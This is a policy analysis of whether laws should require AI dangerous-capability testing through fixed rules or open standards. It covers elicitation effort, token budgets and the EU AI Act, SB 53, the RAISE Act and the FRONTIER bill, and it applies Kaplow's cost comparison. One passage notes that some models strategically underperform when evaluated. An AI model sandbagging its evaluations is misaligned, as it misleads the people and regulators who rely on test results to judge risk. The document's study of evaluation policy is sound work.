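# Rules versus standards in specifying how thoroughly AI models must be tested

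## What a duty to test thoroughly has to specify

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. Much of this testing began voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act now requires it for the most advanced general-purpose models, and legislators in the United States have proposed their own requirements. A law that requires testing must either specify how thoroughly developers have to test or leave that decision to someone else.

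A legislature can write the tests into the law, which makes the duty a rule. It can also require thorough testing in general terms and leave a regulator or a court to decide afterwards what that required, which makes the duty a standard. In road traffic law, a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Much of the difficulty in drafting a testing duty is that a model's test score, unlike a car's speed, changes with the time spent measuring it.

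### Why the score depends on effort

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, extra computation, repeated attempts or further training, so that a test measures its full ability. Under-elicitation is testing so weakly that the result understates that ability. Stronger elicitation can greatly improve a model's results. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a 2025 guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites work by the evaluation group METR on certain multi-step tasks, where changes in elicitation affected results much more than changes of model version did.

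The simplest kind of effort is repetition. Suppose that a model solves a given task in 5% of independent attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which comes to 5% for a single attempt, about 40% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from a run of failures:

| Attempts | Chance that a model with a 5% success rate succeeds at least once | Highest success rate per attempt that an unbroken run of failures leaves open (95% confidence) |
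|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 3% |

Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four, which would be very useful to an attacker who can make forty attempts.

Developers allow different numbers of attempts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared what eight developers had reported about the elicitation of their 2025 models. Anthropic reported some virology results as success in at least one of 5 attempts, OpenAI reported hacking results as success in at least one of 12, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. On the same task, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would score 23% with 5 attempts, 46% with 12 and 92% with 50. The institute found no mention of elicitation from the other five developers, among them Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

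Repeated attempts may help an attacker less than this arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. First, the arithmetic treats 5% as the success rate on one task, whereas published scores are usually averages over many. If a model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, its average is also 5%, and a hundred attempts will not raise it. Second, repetition helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked, which is easy when the aim is to open a locked system and much harder when the output is a laboratory protocol. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of knowing whether an answer is right by letting models submit repeated answers within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25 percentage points when the model received feedback on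 whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it did not.

### What else a tester can vary

The duty also has to specify how much computation a model gets per attempt, and there is strong evidence that this affects results. Testers usually cap it in tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, reports that about 8% of the hacking tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and perhaps 30% at 50 million, a difference that could move it across a threshold in a risk assessment.

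AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the same effect in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, with a success rate of four in five. With 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours at the same success rate. No model limited to less than 30 million tokens completed a simulated network attack that AISI estimates would take an expert around 20 hours. Long tasks need more tokens, so a tight cap cuts off the hardest tasks first, which are often the most important for safety.

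More computation raises scores much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that evaluators typically use with much larger ones. The larger budget added about 12 points on average on Humanity's Last Exam and about the same on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, though the gain varied widely between models. It added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that evaluators already run with generous budgets, and on HealthBench, a medical test. A legislator therefore could not set one token budget for all subjects without wasting money in some and missing abilities in others. In AISI's suite of hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so their scores at that cap are lower bounds on what they can do.

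Whether a model can use such a budget depends on its tools and supporting software. Evaluators place the model inside a program, often called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, both AISI and McFadyen and colleagues used software that replaced the earlier part of a long run with a summary so that work could continue. Without such summaries, much of a 50-million-token budget could go unused. A prompt that leads the model to break a problem into parts may also succeed where a plain question fails.

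A tester with sufficient access can go further and fine-tune the model, which means training it on examples of the task. This is especially relevant when anyone can freely download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because outsiders can then fine-tune it too and the developer can't stop them. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues for elicitation testing before release because the developer no longer controls the model after an open release.

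Safeguards are a separate source of error. Developers train public versions of their models to refuse dangerous requests, and in test results a refusal can look like an inability to do the task. Testing the public version may therefore give a fair picture of what an ordinary user can obtain today, but a misleading one of what someone could obtain by getting around the refusals. For this reason, some developers run certain tests on a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse.

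Expert time is the hardest of these variables to quantify. A model may fail for reasons largely unrelated to its ability, such as a faulty tool or a blocked web page, and a specialist who reads the record of the run can often find and remove the obstacle. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) treats this manual work as necessary for finding the upper limit of what a model can do, but impractical across hundreds of tasks. A law that requires many tests may therefore leave experts too little time to do each one thoroughly.

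A developer's statement that it "tested the model" conveys little unless the developer also states how much effort it put into eliciting the model's abilities. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that the model did not display it under those conditions, and some models can strategically underperform when evaluated. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* concludes that developers should publish results as lower bounds, together with the conditions of elicitation. A company that wants to advertise its model has good reason to elicit well, but in a test for dangerous abilities a low score clears the way to release, and the developer can get one without cheating if it simply stops testing early.

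### Two sample clauses

The two clauses below state the same duty, one as a rule and the other as a standard. The standard takes its required level of testing from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025.

| Fixed clause | Open clause |
|---|---|
| Before releasing a model, the developer shall run Test T on it, with 100 independent attempts at each task and a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, and shall report the share of tasks that the model solves at least once. | Before releasing a model, the developer shall test it for dangerous capabilities, using at least state-of-the-art elicitation. |

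Meeting the numbers in the fixed clause is demanding but affordable. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, 100 attempts at each of 71 tasks, the number in AISI's hacking suite, would cost about $71,000.

The clauses differ in when someone fixes their content. A rule is a legal command whose content the lawmaker fixes before people act, while a standard is one whose content a regulator, court or other judge settles afterwards. These definitions follow *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the economic analysis from which much of the later discussion starts. (A *technical* standard is a detailed document from a standards body, which either a rule or a legal standard can use.) A developer under the open clause still has to decide what to do before release, by predicting what the eventual judge will accept.

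Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats timing and detail as separate features of legal commands, though they are easy to confuse. The sample clauses illustrate the difference. If the fixed clause were shortened to "run Test T", it would still be a rule, but a crude one. Under the open clause, a regulator might write forty pages of detailed reasons covering prompts, tools, token budgets and staff qualifications, but only after the developer had acted.

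How strict a duty is is a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. If the fixed clause required one attempt instead of 100, it would still be a rule, but it would catch almost nothing. The open clause would be a lenient standard if it asked for "customary" elicitation, and a very harsh one if it demanded the best elicitation anyone could achieve. Arguments that rules are weak or that standards are burdensome are often about how strictly they have been set.

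Real provisions tend to mix rules and standards. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum between specific rules and high-level principles, its term for something close to standards, and notes that hybrids are far more common than pure versions. One of its examples of a possible rule is that "before releasing a frontier AI system, it must be evaluated for dangerous model capabilities". This fixes in advance whether and when the developer has to test, but not how much effort the testing requires. A single attempt with a poor prompt might satisfy it, or a court might read a requirement of adequacy into it, in which case it works as a standard on effort, the point that decides the result.

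The fixed clause is also incomplete, because it specifies the number of attempts and tokens but not the tools, prompts, fine-tuning or safeguards. A developer could make all 100 attempts on a version that refuses every request, report a score of zero and comply fully. The open clause covers all of these variables but sets no quantity for any of them.

### The decisions a drafter faces

Whichever clause a drafter starts from, they have to decide who sets the content of the duty, when and at what level it is set, how it changes over time, and what a developer gains by complying.

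Besides a legislature or court, a regulator could set the content of the duty by writing Test T under powers that the statute gives it, or the statute could refer to a document from a standards body. Schuett and colleagues observe that under principles the regulated companies do much of this work themselves, by interpreting the principle and choosing how to comply. Developers have most of the expertise, but they also benefit from a low score, so who reviews their interpretation matters as much as who makes it.

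The parts of the duty need not all be specified at the same time. A statute could require in advance that testing use a version of the model without safeguards, since that requirement is unlikely to become wrong, and leave the token budget to later judgement. Rules and standards also impose costs on the people who write the law, comply with it and enforce it, and these costs depend on when the details are specified.

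The drafter needs a reference point for how much effort to require, since "as much effort as possible" has no limit. The reference point could be what other developers do or what an attacker could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades developers' published safety policies, quotes one policy under which the resources for elicitation should match those of the actors in the relevant threat scenario. The review gave the policy 75% on this point and asked for more detail about what those resources were assumed to be. The criticism is fair, because a duty to match "the attacker" doesn't settle the amount of effort unless it specifies which attacker, and a lone amateur and a state intelligence service would justify very different budgets.

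The required amount of testing will have to change under either clause. AISI's earlier estimates of hacking ability used 2.5 million tokens per task, a twentieth of the budget in the fixed clause. Someone with the authority to amend the fixed clause has to change that budget as practice advances. Under the open clause, the required effort rises without an amendment, but developers and regulators may disagree about how far it has risen by a given date.

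Neither sample clause specifies the legal effect of compliance. The requirement may be a floor, in which case a developer that meets it can still face liability or stricter duties, or a safe harbour, in which case meeting it protects the developer from liability or penalties. The drafter has to specify this separately, and it can matter more than the choice between a rule and a standard. A full safe harbour attached to the fixed clause would protect even the developer that made its 100 attempts on a model that refused them all.

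## How current laws and bills word the testing duty

The EU's AI Act and the frontier-AI laws of California and New York are closer to the open sample clause than to the fixed one, because none of them names a test, a number of attempts or a token budget. The AI Act sets a demanding level of testing and leaves others to work out what it means in practice. The two state laws set no level, but require a developer to write, publish and follow its own plan for assessing dangerous abilities. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, builds on the states' approach by adding federal minimum requirements and, for the largest companies, an outside judgement on whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

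| Text | Whom it binds | Operative words | Who supplies the depth of testing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | Standards bodies and the Code of Practice at first, the Commission and the EU courts in the end | In force; the duty has applied since August 2025 |
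| EU Code of Practice, Measure 3.2 | Providers that sign the Code | "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" | The Code's appendix and the provider, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | Published July 2025; voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework | The developer | In force since January 2026 |
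| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Much the same group as in California | A duty to publish and follow a framework, modelled on California's | The developer | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER bill, section 4(a) | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework | The developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | Before House committees |
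| FRONTIER bill, section 5 | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | A licensed private assessor | Before House committees |

### The European Union

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave badly.

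The phrase combines standardised protocols with the state of the art, and the two don't fit together easily. A standardised protocol has already been agreed and written down, so a developer can read it before starting work. But the state of the art often changes faster than anyone can revise a document. For example, a protocol that fixed AISI's earlier budget of 2.5 million tokens per hacking task would soon have been out of date.

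The Act doesn't define "state of the art", so either idea could arguably prevail in such a case. A developer could say that the legislature chose "standardised" to spare companies from having to adopt every new research method. The better reading is probably that the protocol has to reflect the state of the art at the time of the test, since "reflecting" would otherwise add very little meaning. On that reading, an outdated protocol is not enough, even if many developers use it.

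Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Code is voluntary, and providers can use it to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof. Samwald, Bengio and other working-group chairs and vice-chairs drafted its Safety and Security chapter. In Measure 3.2, signatories commit to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The glossary defines state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that "goes beyond best practice".

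Under this definition, a signatory to the Code that tests as well as its competitors may still fall short, because the reference point is the most advanced work in the field. If the duty were only to follow customary practice, a developer could defend itself by showing that it tested as well as its competitors, even if they tested poorly.

Under this definition, developers have the burden of knowing where the forefront is. Suppose one company finds a prompting method that doubles scores on biology tasks and keeps it secret. Its competitors can't reasonably have a duty to use a method they have never heard of. If the company publishes the method on Monday, it is also hard to believe a competitor releasing a model on Tuesday must already have adopted it. The definition contains no grace period and no test of how widely available a method must be, so the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises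 providers, has to decide these questions.

Measure 3.2 fixes some requirements in advance. Evaluations must cover the modalities relevant to the risk, such as text or images, and use methods appropriate to the model and the risk. They must also include open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour rather than scoring the model on a set list of tasks. The measure gives examples of suitable methods, including benchmarks, simulations and human uplift studies, which test how much better people perform a task with the model's help. Signatories can choose among these or use other methods. An appendix adds requirements for elicitation.

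The Code is more exact about timing. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment at least before it places a model on the market. During development, it also runs lighter evaluations at trigger points it chooses, for example by time or training computation. These evaluations need not meet the appendix's requirements, so the strictest demands apply mainly to the full assessment. This is sensible, because a developer that had to run state-of-the-art evaluations at every trigger point would have fewer experts available for the most important one.

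#### The exception for less advanced methods

The Code's first recital, one of the introductory statements that guide how the commitments are interpreted, softens the demand. It recognises that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Measure 3.2 doesn't repeat this exception, so a signatory that relies on it has to argue that the measure should be read in light of the recital.

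The exception makes sense for models that plainly lack a dangerous ability. If a risk depends on interpreting images and the model accepts only text, no elaborate test is necessary. The exception is much harder to use when the evidence is a series of failed attempts to elicit the ability, because such failures can seldom prove "conclusively" that the ability is absent. A developer relying on the exception therefore usually needs another reason to believe the model is safe, such as evidence that a more capable, well-tested model turned out to be harmless.

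Other recitals also allow some flexibility. Scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and small and medium-sized companies should have simplified ways to comply where appropriate. If a provider achieves equal or better safety outcomes more efficiently, the Code treats that as an advance in the state of the art. This helps a developer that can show, for example, that 20 well-chosen attempts find as much as 100 careless ones.

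#### Allowing for weak tests

The Code also addresses thoroughness later, when a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories define risk tiers by what a model can do, and Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin when they compare a model with those tiers. The margin must account for possible under-elicitation. If a tier begins at a score of 50%, a model scores 30%, and stronger elicitation could plausibly add 25 points, the developer should treat the tier as reached.

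Unlike the fixed sample clause, this lets developers choose between spending more on testing to justify a narrow margin and testing less but accepting a wide one. The weakness is that developers set the margin themselves, subject only to the requirement that it be "appropriate", and they need good evidence about elicitation to know how far their tests fall short.

The AI Office can check the decision because each signatory must send it a report before placing a model on the market. The report must describe how the signatory elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Those samples could expose a test in which the model refused every request. The Code sets figures for documents and deadlines, such as the five-sample minimum and a review of the developer's safety framework at least every 12 months, but leaves the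 amount of testing effort open.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The first, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks.

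The framework must cover, among other subjects, how the developer approaches defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, how it uses third parties to assess risks, and how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. SB 53 therefore specifies which topics the framework must cover and requires the developer to follow it, but does not specify how demanding it must be.

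The developer therefore writes its own rule. Suppose that company A promises in its framework to make 100 attempts at every task, but runs only 60. It has broken its framework and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Company B promises "testing appropriate to the risk" and runs one attempt. It has a good argument that it complied, although it tested far less than company A.

This gives developers a reason to publish vague plans, or to promise less than they do. But customers, journalists and competitors can read the frameworks, and an unusually empty one may embarrass its developer. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could apply to a developer that presents the score from a single attempt as the limit of the model's ability. But the law exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances,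 and the prohibition doesn't require a second attempt.

One argument for starting this way is that legislators in 2025 had little basis for choosing a token budget, and published frameworks let regulators see how developers test before anyone writes a stricter requirement. This argument depends on the frameworks containing enough detail to learn from, so it is weakest for elicitation, about which many developers had published nothing.

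New York's legislature initially went further. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 required large developers to describe their testing procedures in detail and to record their tests fully enough for a third party to repeat them. It also prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The record-keeping duty set no minimum effort, but repeating a test requires knowing the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computation used, so an assessor could have seen from the records how weak a test was. The prohibition would have given the assessor a reason to care about weak tests, because a developer can't judge whether a risk is unreasonable from a test that was bound to find nothing.

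Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments. The amendments replaced most of these provisions with a framework duty modelled on California's. The amended Act has the same gap as SB 53. Illinois followed with its own statute, SB 315.

The wording of California's SB 53 has already influenced Congress, where the FRONTIER bill uses the same verbs for its central duty. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

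### The FRONTIER bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Science Committee. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version on 19 November and said the full text would follow. H.R. 9925 as introduced contains the July wording.

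The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification by the developer. It divides developers into tiers by their revenue and spending on AI over the previous 36 months. Because the bill counts spending as well as revenue, it can set a much lower revenue threshold than California's and cover a company that has spent billions on training but has only begun to sell its models. All of these thresholds are rules in the strict sense, and a company can work out from its own accounts whether the bill would apply to it.

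#### The framework duty

The duties are less exact. Under section 4(a), a large frontier developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it identifies risk thresholds, assesses whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and uses the results to decide on release and internal use. As in California, the developer must have a plan, but the law doesn't specify how hard it has to try. A third party would audit the developer every year, but it would check whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework, so an honest auditor could approve company B's single attempt.

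Section 3(b) could close this gap. It requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation within 180 days of enactment and to update them afterwards. The regulations must cover every item in section 4(a), including capability assessment. The Under Secretary could therefore turn part of an open-ended duty into a rule without further legislation.

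It is uncertain whether this power extends to the depth of testing. The bill authorises requirements for frameworks, which it defines as sets of "documented technical and organizational protocols". On a narrow reading, the Under Secretary could require a framework to state the number of attempts and the token budget, but could not set the numbers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", which is some reason for caution. The text better supports the broader reading, on which the Under Secretary could set the numbers, because a framework includes a protocol for assessing risk, and a minimum requirement for a protocol can naturally include a minimum amount of testing. The duty to comply with the framework would then make that amount binding. A drafter who wants this result should still say so expressly, or a developer will have an easy objection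 to the first regulation that sets a number.

Even the narrow reading would improve on company B's framework. If every developer has to state its testing effort, the annual auditor has a definite claim to check, and outsiders can compare developers.

The bill also requires a report with each new frontier model, describing the risk assessments done under the framework and their results. The developer may not knowingly include inaccurate statements or "convey a false impression" in this report. A developer that knows its test was weak but still reports the score as the model's full ability might violate this provision. A developer that never tried a stronger test probably would not, because it would not know that its test was weak. The provision helps prevent misleading reports, but it gives developers no reason to test more and could even discourage them from doing so.

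#### The test of benefits and risks

For very large developers, section 5 would also have a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

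The natural way to apply the definition is to compare expected values. If *B* is the expected benefit of the model, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *H* the harm that it would cause, mitigation is acceptable when

*B* > *p* × *H*.

If a model has an expected benefit of $10 billion and a possible harm of $100 billion, it passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 10%. If the benefit is $50 billion, it passes if the probability is below 50%. Few people would accept a 40% chance of catastrophe in exchange for a very useful product, and an assessor could give extra weight to severe harm, since the bill doesn't prescribe a formula. But the text does allow more valuable models to carry more risk, and it doesn't distinguish between the people who benefit and the people who are harmed.

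Testing affects this comparison through the estimate of *p*. In the first example, a developer that tests weakly might estimate the probability of catastrophe at 1%, when a stronger test would have suggested 15%. The model would pass at 1% and fail at 15%. An IVO can't do its job properly without asking how good the estimate is, so the adequacy test implies some duty to test thoroughly even though it never mentions elicitation. The word "ensure" in the definition strengthens this point, because a developer can hardly ensure a result if its estimate of *p* is a guess.

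The implied duty is limited, however, because the definition compares total benefit with total risk, rather than the benefit of one more precaution with its cost. Suppose the same model, with its benefit of $10 billion, has an expected catastrophic harm of $2 billion, and another $1 million of testing would reveal a flaw whose repair would reduce that harm by $1 billion. The extra testing is plainly worthwhile, but the model satisfies the definition without it, so an assessor who applied the definition literally would have no ground for requiring it. A drafter could avoid this by also requiring developers to take every further precaution, including further testing, whose expected benefit exceeds its cost.

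The bill leaves room for more specific requirements here too. The Under Secretary would issue minimum requirements for IVO assessments, and each organisation applying for a licence would have to submit its proposed benchmarks and methods. A very large developer could therefore learn a good deal about what its duty requires before an assessment began. Developers in the lower tiers would have only their own frameworks and the federal minimum requirements for those frameworks.

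### Other proposals in Congress

A Senate draft reported in September 2026 uses a duty of care. In ordinary negligence law, this means taking the precautions a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, and courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. The FRONTIER definition lacks this comparison, under which a developer that declined to spend $1 million on testing to remove $1 billion of expected harm would have acted unreasonably. A duty of care also leaves more to the court, which would usually decide how much testing had been reasonable only after an accident, when it is already known which test would have found the problem.

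Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for AI legislation on 7 October 2026. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a role for the federal government in testing, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the framework as a comprehensive response to "catastrophic" risks. A federal role could change who decides how much effort is enough. If a government body runs the tests, it chooses the prompts and budgets, and the developer's main duty becomes giving testers access to the right version of the model, with enough time and computation to use it. These principles are not yet statutory wording, and a federal testing role could accompany either a rule or a standard for the developer's own tests.

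The most recent proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published in outline on the same day as Trahan's update. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the legislation would require safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy said it would give companies "clear rules" and bring in outsiders to check their work. Jacobs described it as a minimum that states could exceed, whereas the FRONTIER bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on several of the same subjects.

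The three sponsors released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026, Targeted News Service reported. Legislators circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill, so the sponsors can still change the wording of the testing duty.

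## Fixing the content before or after the fact

A legislature that writes a detailed testing requirement has to pay for the research behind it. If it writes only "test adequately", it avoids most of that expense, but every developer, and anyone who later judges a developer's work, then has to work out what adequate testing involves. Kaplow's 1992 article compares these costs.

### Kaplow's comparison

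The analysis covers three stages of a legal command, beginning with the making of the law. A rule costs more to make than a standard because the lawmaker has to find out in advance what people should do. For a testing rule, that means paying specialists to run experiments, consulting developers and settling on numbers, whereas a standard can be a single sentence.

Next, developers decide how to act. Under a rule, they can read what is required. Under a standard, they have to predict what a regulator or court will later demand, and they may need lawyers and technical advisers to do so. Finally, a regulator or court enforces the law. To apply a rule, it only has to establish the facts, such as whether the developer made 100 attempts, while to apply a standard it also has to decide what the developer should have done.

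The lawmaker pays to write a rule once, while the costs of advice and enforcement recur every time someone acts, so rules suit conduct that is frequent and similar. Millions of drivers face much the same question about speed every day, and it is far cheaper to answer it once for all of them. When a situation is rare or differs each time, it is cheaper to answer questions only as they arise, because a lawmaker who tried to provide for everything would pay for many answers that nobody needed.

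Kaplow also expects rules to influence behaviour more than standards do. Advice about a rule is cheaper, so more people get it and act on what the law requires. A developer that finds it too expensive to predict how a standard will be applied will guess, probably in its own favour. The advantage of rules depends on their content, since developers can also follow a bad rule closely.

A standard becomes more like a rule as decisions accumulate. Suppose a court holds that ten attempts per task were too few for a test of hacking ability. The next developer to run such a test knows this before it starts, so on that point the law's content is now fixed in advance. The legislature has postponed the work of answering the question until a real case required it. But other developers learn nothing from a confidential settlement, and a decision guides them only if the court publishes its reasons and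 later cases resemble the first one.

#### Simple rules and detailed rules

A common objection to rules is that they restrict harmless conduct (over-inclusion) and miss harmful conduct (under-inclusion). A duty to make 100 attempts with every model would waste effort on models that plainly lack the ability, and it would miss a danger that appears only after fine-tuning. Kaplow argues that rules have these faults when they are simple, not because they are rules. A longer rule could vary the number of attempts by subject and require fine-tuning for models with downloadable weights. A simple standard would have the same faults as a simple rule. A court that asked only whether the developer had made "a reasonable number of attempts" would overlook poor prompts and missing tools, just as the 100-attempt rule would.

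The fair comparison is therefore between a rule and a standard of equal detail. In practice, though, rules tend to be simpler, because someone who writes a detailed rule has to provide for situations that may never occur, whereas a judge applying a standard needs to consider only the one that did.

More detail also makes a rule harder to use. Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) proposes judging a regulation by whether its words have a clear and widely shared meaning, whether people can apply it without great effort, and whether it produces the conduct the regulator wants. Diver's main example is the retirement of airline pilots. A rule that grounds every pilot at 60 is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds many fit pilots and lets some unfit younger ones keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" covers the right pilots but gives little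 guidance. A formula that combines age with medical measurements might match the risk quite well, but it would take a great deal of work to apply. A testing rule that set separate numbers for every subject, type of model and method of release would have much the same problem as the formula.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. They show how the comparison works and are not estimates of what any real law would cost.

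| Cost | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | $20 million | $2 million |
| Legal advice, for each model release | $0.1 million | $0.5 million |
| Review of a release, when one takes place | $0.2 million | $3 million |

Suppose that the regulator reviews one release in ten. The average cost of review is then $0.02 million per release under the rule and $0.3 million under the standard. With legal advice added, each release costs $0.12 million under the rule and $0.80 million under the standard. For *N* releases, the total costs in millions of dollars are

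Rule: 20 + 0.12*N*

Standard: 2 + 0.80*N*

The rule costs $18 million more to write than the standard and saves $0.68 million per release. Since 18 ÷ 0.68 is about 26.5, the rule is cheaper only if one version covers at least 27 releases before it needs replacing.

Whether it governs that many depends on how often developers release models and how long the version remains usable. The next table shows how many millions of dollars choosing the rule saves. A minus sign means the standard is cheaper.

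| Releases per year | Version lasts 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −14.6 | −11.2 | −4.4 | +2.4 |
| 20 | −11.2 | −4.4 | +9.2 | +22.8 |
| 40 | −4.4 | +9.2 | +36.4 | +63.6 |

With 20 releases a year, the rule loses money if it lasts one year but saves money if it lasts two. A drafter therefore needs to know roughly how quickly tests go out of date, which can happen very quickly in AI.

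A standard doesn't need rewriting when the first version of the rule expires, so the second version of the rule has to recover its whole cost. That takes 30 releases if the second version costs $20 million, but only 8 if the regulator can reuse most of the old text and revise it for $5 million. A cheap amendment procedure could help the rule more than a very good first version would.

#### Adding the cost of wrong outcomes

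So far the example leaves out whether the testing works. Suppose each wrong outcome (a dangerous model that passes or a harmless one that the developer holds back) costs society $50 million on average. If an outdated rule causes two more wrong outcomes per hundred releases than the standard would, it adds $1 million to the cost of each release. This is more than the $0.68 million the rule saves per release, so the rule never breaks even. If instead developers misread the standard so often that it causes two more wrong outcomes per hundred releases than the rule would, the rule saves $1.68 million per release and breaks even after 11 releases.

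A rule may also start out accurate and become less accurate over time. If a new rule is as accurate as the standard, but each year of age adds one wrong outcome per hundred releases, then after about 16 months the extra errors cost more than the rule saves on advice and review, and the regulator should replace it. With 20 releases a year, the rule has by then recovered only about $9 million of the extra $18 million it cost to write. With 40 releases a year, it has recovered about $18.5 million, just enough to cover that extra cost.

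For very large harms, accuracy matters much more than administrative cost. If a wrong outcome costs $1 billion, one extra wrong outcome in about 1,470 releases eliminates the rule's entire advantage. The choice between a rule and a standard then depends almost entirely on which catches more of the dangerous models.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Testing duties apply to few companies, since most current laws and bills take effect only above high thresholds. These companies' models also differ in what they can do and in how people access them. Kaplow's analysis favours a standard when the regulated acts are few and varied, as they are here.

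The analysis depends on the number of acts rather than the number of companies, and a single release involves many decisions. For each release, developers must decide whether to test a version without safeguards, what to record about each run and how to report repeated attempts. These questions recur even when the models are very different. A rule that answers one of them could be worth writing long before a rule that prescribes a whole test programme is.

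The sums are also small for the industry. In the invented example, advice and review for 20 releases a year under the standard cost $16 million, whereas the FRONTIER bill's framework duty begins at $1 billion of AI spending. For companies of that size, legal fees alone are a weak argument against an open duty, though they would matter more if a law also covered small developers.

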